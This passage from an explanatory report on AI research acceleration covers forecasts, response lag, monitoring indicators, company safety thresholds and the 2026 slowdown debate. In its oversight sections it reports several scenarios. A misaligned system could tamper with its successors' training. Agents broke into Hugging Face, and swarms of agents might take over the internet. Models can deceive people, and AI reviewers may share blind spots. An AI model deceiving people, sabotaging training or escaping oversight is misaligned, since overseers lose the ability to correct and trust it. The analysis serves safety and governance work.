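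Finally, much depends on the order in which AI acquires different skills. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have about an even chance of completing some software engineering jobs that would take a person years or even decades. These jobs were easy and inexpensive to check and required few new ideas. The same essay put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%.

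Suppose AI becomes expert at programming in 2027 but cannot choose good experiments until 2032. Research speeds up early, but people still decide what to try for five years. If AI instead gains both skills in 2029, research speeds up later, but human decisions stop holding it back three years sooner. The two paths might have similar scores on a capability index in 2028.

The order in which AI gains capabilities also matters outside research. If AI learns to find software flaws before it can reliably repair them, attackers get an advantage they would not have if both skills arrived together.

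### Dates and consequences

Even if we knew when AI research would accelerate, we would not know what would happen as a result. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute found a large difference between these two questions in a pilot survey. The respondents were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" with excellent records in general forecasting contests.

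One question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that effective compute, which counts both chips and better algorithms, would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The last such period begins in January 2027, so nobody can score the forecasts yet.

The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. These medians became 20.5% and 18% when participants were asked to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects, so evidence of that kind could settle most of the two groups' disagreement about pace. A superhuman score on day-long research tasks would not settle it, because many participants already expected AI to reach that level by 2027.

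The groups disagreed much more about the effects on society. The survey covered four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap.

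In their written explanations, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use. The superforecasters were divided on whether it meant AGI, and they expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent extreme outcomes. Better measurements of AI research would do little to settle this disagreement.

The medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Some participants may also have understood the definitions differently. Still, the gap on social effects is large enough that it is hard to dismiss.

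Faster progress also makes errors about dates more serious. If software quality triples every year, a forecaster whose dates are six months off will misjudge its level by a factor of about 1.7. If growth is ten times as fast, the same six months lead to an error of a factor of 243. Someone planning for a particular year could then be preparing for a different kind of system from the one that exists.

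### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasts for 2026 mostly underestimated AI progress. A METR researcher who made predictions for the year on 14 January wrote in Planned Obsolescence a month later that those about software engineering already looked much too conservative. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year, and METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. METR then measured a factor of 1.9 at Anthropic. Mowshowitz, who had already expected fast progress, changed his view only slightly.

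Redwood Research's earlier essay *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecast that AI might make research engineering at leading companies about twice as fast by early 2027. Since engineering is only one part of research, this implied that the pace of overall progress would less than double. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic passed that pace several months early.

Forecasters cannot fix their predictions by expecting everything sooner. Before METR's 2025 trial, experts predicted that AI would cut the time developers needed by 38% to 39%, and the developers themselves predicted 24%, according to a summary reproduced by 3Blue1Brown. With AI, the developers took 19% longer. Predictions for 2025 as a whole were too high on some measures and too low on others. In an AI Digest survey that year, which Epoch AI helped to analyse, respondents expected a top score of 88% on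 SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by the end of the year, but the best model reached 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, in which a fictional company automates programming in early 2027 and develops superintelligence by the end of that year. This timeline is somewhat faster than its team expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, explains that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028, and that other team members expected it later. The essay suggests treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning the team gave about a one in five chance of events moving even faster.

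In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The details were mixed:

- The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a predicted 85%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months after the scenario had a leading company reach that level.
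- The leading American companies were zero to two months apart, while the scenario had the leader three to nine months ahead.

The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. Averaging all 15 directly gives 75%. The two were also grading their own work, although they published the individual results.

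In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's figure at Anthropic in October was also 1.9, which Mowshowitz considers several months ahead of the scenario. The match is partly luck, because the scenario compares research with AI to research without it, whereas METR's baseline already included some help from AI and its figure also reflects other causes. Still, the scenario was much closer than forecasts of almost no acceleration.

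Kokotajlo and Lifland have kept revising their forecast dates. In February, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of programming was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. They also guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be difficult to be highly confident whether an explosive takeoff would begin in 2027. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published further updates in April and August.

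### What researchers and forecasters expect

People who work on AI disagree about acceleration too. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, published in March 2026. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or non-profits.

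Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI first assists programmers and later develops AI by itself. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and how soon. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear route through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new concepts. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to have more difficulty with the ideas.

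Both camps may be biased. Company researchers see progress first-hand, but their employers attract people who already believe in rapid progress, and those employers depend on investors who want to hear about it. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one interviewee said that raising the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Averaging their views would not necessarily remove either bias.

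Seventeen interviewees expected companies or governments to keep more systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer to the narrower question of whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected the models to stay internal and a fifth expected public release. If the models do stay internal, future forecasters will have even less public evidence.

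The sample was small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 took part, ten of them through personal contacts or recommendations. The interviews also took place before the acceleration that METR measured. One professor suggested that 10,000 lines of entirely correct code would be an important milestone. About 14 months later, the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines long, though checking a proof is easier than checking most software.

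More recent forecasts still vary widely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

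The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published in November, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Such a wide spread is reasonable if small differences in the strength of feedback can determine whether there is an explosion or a long wait.

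Greenblatt's dates lie between these two. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he expected fully automated AI research around 2030 or 2031, and AI that beats every human at any job around 2033. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures on automation and got earlier dates, with Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that research plausibly close to fully automated by the end of the year. This result depends on the remaining work being no harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over. OpenAI's target of building an AI researcher by March 2028 is weaker evidence because it is a company's goal, not a neutral forecast.

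Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, forecast consequences as well as dates. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. Someone could accept Patel's dates but reject Christiano's conclusion, for example because they expect developers to keep control of highly capable systems. Erdil's median date is also compatible with Christiano's concern, because a takeover might not require AI to automate every job first.

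### The case for predictability

Some things about AI have been fairly predictable. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months for six years, even as individual models and companies came and went. Aggregate measures like this tend to be steadier than single benchmarks because surprises in different areas partly cancel out. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that compute growth was mostly on schedule, and that METR's stricter 80% time horizon for programming had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their April 2025 model. The trajectory they originally published was less accurate because of an error in the graph, and progress ran at only 0.66 times the pace it predicted.

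Epoch AI tested for acceleration using data prepared in four ways, for example by including only the main numbered releases or by filling in the days between record-setting models. Its main conclusions held in all four.

A trend can hold for a long time and then break. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a faster-than-exponential curve to two thousand years of world population. As Li and colleagues recount, the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade, and the prediction failed. AI trends have changed pace at least once, in 2024, and again at Anthropic in late 2025. They could change again when AI takes over more of the research, or when money or chips run short.

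AI has become good at forecasting. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that in September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines and which no AI had won before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compared the ten best AI forecasters with a team of ten professionals on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from a lead of 20 points in spring 2025.

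These results make AI a useful source of advice about the next few months, but they are much weaker evidence that it can forecast the next ten years. Short-range questions resolve quickly, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes, and similar past events often provide a good starting estimate. Forecasters have neither quick feedback nor similar past events to help them predict the first fully automated research laboratory.

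The growth formula shows that a forecast's short-range accuracy can be weak evidence of its long-range accuracy. With g0 at 1 per year, software quality rises 1.30-fold in three months if φ is 0.4 and 1.28-fold if φ is 0.02, so a forecaster who assumed the wrong value would still be almost exactly right. After two years, quality has risen 56-fold with the higher φ and 7.7-fold with the lower.

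## Why acceleration leaves less time to respond

People who cannot forecast a problem reliably have to wait for signs of it and then react. The *response lag* is the time from the first sign of a problem to a working countermeasure, which might be a law, a vaccine or a fix for old software. If the response lag is 24 months, then the faster AI improves, the more capable the systems will be by the time the countermeasure works.

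| Doubling time of the capability measure | Growth in 24 months | Lag that would keep growth to fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4-fold | 24 months |
| 6 months | 16-fold | 12 months |
| 3 months | 256-fold | 6 months |

METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, it grows about 11-fold in 24 months. Tadepalli used a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023, which gives 48-fold growth over 24 months. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months, which gives 256-fold growth. The recent estimates are uncertain because METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated how long the rest would take.

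Growth during the lag is even larger if the doubling time shrinks while people are responding. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, the measure grows more than 2,000-fold in 24 months, compared with 16-fold if every doubling takes six months.

A 16-fold rise in capability does not mean 16 times as much harm. The number also depends on the measure, since a 16-fold longer time horizon corresponds to only about 20 points on Epoch AI's index. Harm also tends to have thresholds. If an attack takes ten hours of skilled work, a rise in the time horizon from one hour to eight may cause no attacks, while the next doubling makes them possible. After that, the damage depends on how many people want to attack, whether they can get the model, and how good the defenses are. But growth during the lag does show how far AI has advanced beyond the systems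 the countermeasure was designed for. For example, a rule written for chatbots may take effect when agents are working unsupervised for days.

### Four steps in the lag

Before a countermeasure works, people have to notice the problem, agree on what to do, do it, and check the result.

People can be slow to notice AI's effects even when they are widespread. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which concerns AI in robots and other machines, points out that these systems replace tasks within jobs, so the disruption is harder to see than when whole jobs disappear. AI can help by searching accident reports or computer logs for unusual patterns, if someone has collected the data and is allowed to share it.

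People often have to follow fixed schedules to reach agreement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the first COVID-19 vaccine in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on emergency approval almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. AI could have summarised the results in minutes, but that would not have shortened the notice period, which exists partly to give outsiders time to prepare.

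Once scientists know a pathogen's genetic sequence, they can already design the code for an mRNA vaccine in hours, according to War on the Rocks (2026). Testing, manufacturing and injecting the vaccine take far longer. AI can also speed up safety checks only so far, because it can analyse data quickly but cannot make a side effect that takes a year to develop appear in a week.

The following made-up figures show what this could mean for a 24-month lag.

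| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 4 months | 1 month |
| Agreeing | 8 months | 7 months |
| Acting | 8 months | 5 months |
| Checking | 4 months | 3 months |
| Total | 24 months | 16 months |

AI has cut the responders' lag by a third, from 24 months to 16. But if the capability measure now doubles every three months instead of every six, it grows about 40-fold during the shorter lag, compared with 16-fold during the longer one. To hold that growth to 16-fold, the responders would have to cut the lag to 12 months.

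### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described why societies tend to respond to new technologies too late. A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the harm is clear, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming", a phrase quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025). According to that paper, Collingridge did not consider the dilemma insurmountable and favoured controls that people can adapt as evidence comes in.

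*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, distinguishes between knowledge of a risk and control over it, and looks at how industrial democracies have managed both. These countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before cleaning them up. They caught up largely because scientists already understood how pollutants behave, and this counts as a success only because the environment did not suddenly collapse in the meantime. Civil aviation and nuclear power have good safety records because technically competent organisations run a limited number of plants or highly standardised aircraft, and can build in several layers of protection.

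Training leading AI models resembles nuclear power in this respect, because a few companies do it in a few very large data centres, but using the finished models does not. The article lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest risks to manage, and general-purpose AI fits that description well. Control is therefore easiest while a model is still inside the company that built it, when outsiders also know least about it.

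Acceleration shortens the period in which people know about a technology's harms and can still change it. If a technology's harm becomes clear after five years and the technology is too entrenched to change after 15, society has ten years to act. If everything happened five times as fast, it would have two years. But evidence may not arrive five times as fast, since some harms take time to develop. If the technology were entrenched after three years, society would have six months to act if the evidence took two and a half years, and no time if it took four.

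Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. If a developer replaces its model every four months, then by the time a year-long study of one model ends, the company is selling a model three generations newer. Legal scholars call law's failure to keep up with technology the "pacing problem". *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

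The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for better evidence can leave society exposed. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that when harm spreads quickly from one system to another, the case for intervening can weaken as the evidence improves, because a late intervention may no longer work.

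### Why threats and defences may speed up unequally

AI might accelerate threats more than defences, which could make it harder for defenders to keep up. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

Suppose designing a virus takes six months, designing a vaccine against it takes another six, and producing and delivering the vaccine takes 18. If AI cuts both designs to two weeks, the attacker's design work becomes 12 times as fast, but the defender's total falls only from 24 months to about 18 and a half. The attacker could then design about 37 more viruses before the first vaccine reached everyone, up from four. The example overstates the attacker's advantage, because making a virus also requires laboratory work, which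 AI speeds up less.

*Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises a RAND Corporation report that found four advantages for attackers in biology and one for defenders. Pathogens spread faster than treatments, attacks cost less than defences, attackers can choose one pathogen while defenders must prepare for all of them, and attackers can try again after failing. Defenders have better access to money, equipment and open science, though cheaper biotechnology could reduce that advantage. Some defences work against many pathogens, so they can be used before anyone identifies the one that is spreading. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest stockpiles of protective equipment and indoor ultraviolet lights.

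Cyber security is different, according to Chan and colleagues, because attack and defence are both largely digital work and could move at the same speed. An AI system that finds a flaw can often help repair it. Defenders can also, in principle, get ahead, because a program that does not change has a finite number of flaws, and a defender who invests enough could find them all before an attacker does.

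Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that this describes only the best-defended organisations. They cite a British government survey in which just 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and a 2017 study that found that turning a flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average. At that speed, a company that updated within two weeks had a fair chance of being in time. If AI can do the same work in a day, attackers have up to 13 days to get in before that company updates.

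Many poorly defended companies have been safe because attacking them was unprofitable. If a break-in earns $5,000 on average but requires $10,000 of expert labour, few criminals will attempt it. If AI reduces the cost to $1,000, the company becomes a target without changing anything. Murphy and Stone expect such companies to invest more in defence, but probably only after suffering substantial damage. AI may therefore make security repairs faster to write but not much faster to install.

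### Less human oversight of the next system

Ord expects a similar imbalance within AI companies. Automated research would probably speed up the development of new capabilities more than it speeds up safety research or the companies' own deliberations. Each new model could also be a larger jump from the last, leaving society less chance to learn from the failures of moderately powerful systems.

Automation can weaken oversight by producing more work than people can read. Suppose a company's engineers used to review all its new code. If AI increases the amount eightfold and the engineers read as much as before, they review one eighth of it. They could concentrate on the riskiest parts, but identifying those parts takes expertise, which Chan and colleagues warn people may lose as they do less of the research themselves.

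AI can review the rest. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* argues that automated oversight may become necessary, despite its shortcomings, because manual checks do not scale. Automated oversight helps less when the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the system it reviews. Two reviewers that each miss 20% of serious flaws would together miss only 4% if their mistakes were unrelated, but could still miss 20% if they were copies of the same model with the same blind spots.

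An undetected fault can also affect later models. Chan and colleagues describe how a *misaligned* system, one with goals its developers did not intend, could "poison" the development of its successors, for example by tampering with their training. If a new generation takes three months and a thorough investigation takes nine, the faulty system could influence three generations before anyone confirms the problem. The company might then have to discard all three while its rivals kept moving ahead.

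This is still a forecast about systems more independent than today's. Automated research can also leave detailed records that human researchers would never have kept, but those records help only if someone can interpret them and has the authority to stop the work.

### How a growing lead weakens checks on power

Chan and colleagues point out that courts, parliaments, rival companies and rival states can restrain one another only while none of them is vastly more capable than the rest. If automated research turned a lead of a few months into a large and growing advantage, the leading company could prepare legal arguments, lobbying campaigns and new products faster than a regulator could read about them. A state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Its rivals might foresee this and threaten to attack first.

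Automation could also remove a less formal check on power. Even dictators need soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that AI systems trained to obey one leader would make those people unnecessary. This danger could arise even if AI stays under human control, because the wrong person could control it.

The spread of AI works against this kind of concentration, because rivals and the public can keep restraining the leader if they have access to nearly equal systems. That protection weakens if the leading companies keep their best models for internal use, or if access to equal software matters less than having enough chips to run it.

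### A century of change in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. As an illustration, they imagine the developments of 1925 to 2025 taking place by 1935. In that timeline, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "filled with far more risks".

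If technology advanced ten times as fast, people would not think and negotiate ten times as fast to match. If everything sped up equally, history would turn out the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to a century of normal technological change in which everybody is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

Governments would have to deal with many major issues during the same few years, including new weapons, the concentration of wealth, the legal status of AI systems that might be conscious, and the ownership of resources in space. They would have less time for each, and their decisions on one would affect the others. For instance, putting all advanced AI development into a single project might reduce racing but give its leaders too much power.

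Some of the decisions would be hard to reverse. For example, a government can't easily take power back from someone who controls an automated army. Early rules can also last a long time. The last major international agreement on outer space has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Some good agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Two rival states might each prefer a guaranteed 20% share of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything, but once one of them has won, it no longer has a reason to share.

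The argument for such rapid change is based on growth rates. Human research effort worldwide grows by about 4% a year. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that running AI was becoming about ten times as efficient each year while the compute available for it grew 2.5-fold, so the work AI could do was growing about 25-fold a year. If AI ever contributed as much to research as people do, total research effort would begin to grow far faster than it ever has.

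New ideas get harder to find as research advances, so by one estimate, making a century of progress in a decade would require at least 600 times as much research effort by the end of that decade. Allowing for slow experiments and limited equipment raises the requirement to 10,000 times as much. Even in the estimate's conservative scenario, with no further growth in training compute and no software feedback loop, research effort grows ten-million-fold.

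The margin looks enormous, but, as in AI research, it depends on whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if the physical steps that AI cannot shorten take up no more than a tenth of the original time. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could choose better experiments, run more of them in parallel, reuse old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. They also point out that average progress does not depend on the slowest field.

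This last point makes a "century" of progress in a decade easier to reach but changes what it means. If a third of all fields went 28 times as fast and the rest did not speed up, the average would still be tenfold. Mathematics and computer science might then advance by 280 years in a decade while medicine advanced by ten. The pattern in 2026 was somewhat similar, as AI proved famous conjectures while many laboratory scientists faced growing backlogs of untested ideas. A tenfold speed-up across most of science therefore seems much less certain than a very large one in mostly digital fields.

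The warning about decisions applies even if the speed-up is less than tenfold. At three times the usual pace, 12 years of change would fit into one four-year presidential term.

### What would make the optimistic replies succeed

AI could also speed up responses by doing more safety research, repairing software and helping officials draft and compare policies. That will be enough only if the help arrives before the threat and the people responsible can use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best publicly available models. Safety research also needs results that people can check. People could write scoring rules for Anthropic's weak-supervision experiment, but nobody has an equally clear way to score whether a much more capable system will behave well in situations its developers never tested.

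MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems should wait for better AI. Searching for drugs by hand makes little sense if AI will soon do it far faster. Waiting works badly when the problem arrives before the AI that could solve it, or when the solution needs years of negotiation or training. It also fails if someone uses an intermediate AI system to seize power, because that person would then control the better AI everyone else was waiting for.

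Slow adoption could leave time to respond, as it has with driverless cars. This would help if the harm requires many organisations to adopt AI and governments use the delay, but not if one attacker could cause the harm alone. Slow adoption can also make matters worse, since companies that take years to adopt new tools may also take months to install security updates. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields long before it does so generally. That would give society useful warning, unless one of the early fields was dangerous.

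Faster progress also brings benefits sooner, which can save lives. If a treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, getting it two years earlier would save 200,000 people. Suppose the same acceleration also raised the chance of a disaster that would kill 100 million. Acceleration would save more lives than it would be expected to take only if it raised that chance by less than 0.2 percentage points, and no current method can measure such a small change in the risk of an unprecedented disaster. The calculation also assumes that the treatment really arrives two years earlier. If clinical trials and manufacturing limit how soon it arrives, faster AI research may add to the risk well before it brings the treatment any closer.

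## Deliberate attempts to monitor or slow acceleration

Anyone who wants to slow AI development has to know how fast it is moving, and AI companies hold most of the evidence. Outsiders can follow chip sales, satellite images of data centres and the benchmark scores of released models. But those scores reflect research that finished months earlier, and they don't cover models that companies keep for themselves.

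### Indicators and reporting rules

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making developers report a standard set of indicators to officials and outside auditors. The fraction of research contributions that come from AI and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient would help show that an acceleration had begun. To judge whether it could last, forecasters would also need to know how each company divides its research spending among staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Without those figures, nobody can estimate the returns to research effort (r) well. Companies would also report how they decide to expand internal use of research systems, how they oversee them, and what goes wrong.

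Any one of these indicators can be misleading on its own. The share of code written by AI can rise without development getting faster, and a single human discovery can suddenly make algorithms more efficient. The indicators are more informative together. If several companies double their spending on AI agents that do research, and each finds more efficiency gains a few months later, AI is a likely cause. Spending also gives earlier warning than test scores, because a company has to run its agents before their work can improve a model.

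*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2026) found no systematic reporting of how much research AI companies have automated, how much compute goes to experiments directed by AI, or how much of models' improvement comes from AI's ideas. It also points out that AI research agents have an insider's access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who compromised one could subtly influence later systems, so reporting security incidents matters as much as reporting speed.

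Chan and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. They cite California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but a company can write such a summary without revealing how fast its research is going.

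Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on research automation in September 2026, but companies choose what to measure and how to define it. Anthropic's finding that AI led 26% of its research work in August can't be compared with a figure from a company that defines AI-led work differently. Outside reviews have also been voluntary, including the risk assessments METR has piloted with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

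### Company thresholds for research acceleration

Some companies' safety policies set thresholds of capability or speed that call for stronger safeguards. As Zinner explains, Anthropic reaches its threshold for automated research if it builds a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it makes, or expects to make, two years' worth of progress in one year. In the second case, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and still greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

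The second route fills a gap that METR had pointed out. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected that the company had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before AI automated all the research. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since February.

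Anthropic published the August report on the 14th, and it covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company again rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, found that Anthropic was noticeably less confident in the rating this time, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2".

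METR saw the private version of the report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than any plausible measurement error. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking they had not.

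The answer also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained progress the company has seen without significant help from AI, and with the pace it would now expect without such help. On METR's central figures, causes other than AI would have raised the pace to about 1.2 by October. The measured pace of 1.9 is only about 1.6 times that. But the earlier period already included some help from AI, so the true factor could be higher. Rodriguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord reads the test scores as showing an acceleration of only about 1.4 times, once he excludes a one-off jump from the larger Mythos model. According to Zvi, however, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from her colleagues' assessment and the policy's wording that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

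On 26 October, Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its sale of shares that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. On 9 November, it published a technical document saying that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, it declared in the share filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

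A company that relies on expectations can act before test scores confirm a trend, but its decision is harder to check. The filing did not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expected from them. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages, so Anthropic may have made the disclosure because investors needed the information rather than because of AI law.

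Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to slow down. Its plans for that point are mostly about safeguards:

- recording critical development activity and using AI to search the records for threats from staff or from AI systems
- ambitious research on security, and systematic tests of models for misalignment
- internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined.

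The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. In November, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

The top risk level in OpenAI's April 2025 policy, "Critical", applied if AI cut the time needed for a generation of improvement to a fifth of what it was in 2024 for several months, or if OpenAI built a superhuman AI research scientist. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework set one threshold for AI progress substantially faster than historical rates and another for AI that could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI. For both, it recommended stronger protection against theft of the model.

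Waiting to confirm that a fivefold pace has lasted several months could be dangerous if progress keeps accelerating. In Chan and colleagues' calculation for fully automated research, the pace rises from twice to five times today's in about five months, then reaches ten times less than two months later. By the time OpenAI had confirmed that the fivefold pace was lasting, the actual pace could be far higher. The calculation leaves out compute shortages, so it is an illustration of how the rule could fail, not a forecast.

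### The 2026 slowdown debate

Calls to slow AI development predate the current acceleration. In 2023 Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, did not sign. Critics including the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru objected that the letter ignored present misuse of AI in favour of hypothetical threats, as recounted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

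In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same. Pressure from its own staff then grew. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that safety researcher Joe Benton left in late August, saying AI companies were "underinvesting in safety", and that Jacob Coxon resigned in early September over what he called a race to self-improving superintelligence.

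On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown across the industry. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

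Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each leading developer would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, particularly China. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

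Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had then. Current models can act independently and deceive people, so researchers can study these problems directly. He hopes to gain a year or two for that work. If a dangerous capability is two years away at the pace before October 2025, it is less than 13 months away at 1.9 times that pace, so returning to the old pace would gain about 11 months. The gain would be larger if progress would otherwise have kept accelerating.

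Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators on similar terms. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details needed work. President Trump and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the call, The Indian Express reports. Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that Trump told foreign leaders in November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

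Since Amodei's essay, the steps companies have taken concern inspection and release more than the pace of research. OpenAI's clearest slowdowns came before the essay, when it paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. After the essay, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic announced terms for its independent evaluators but released Mythos 5.2 in November. METR's assessment, which ran to the end of October, found no sign that Anthropic was slowing down.

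### Antitrust law

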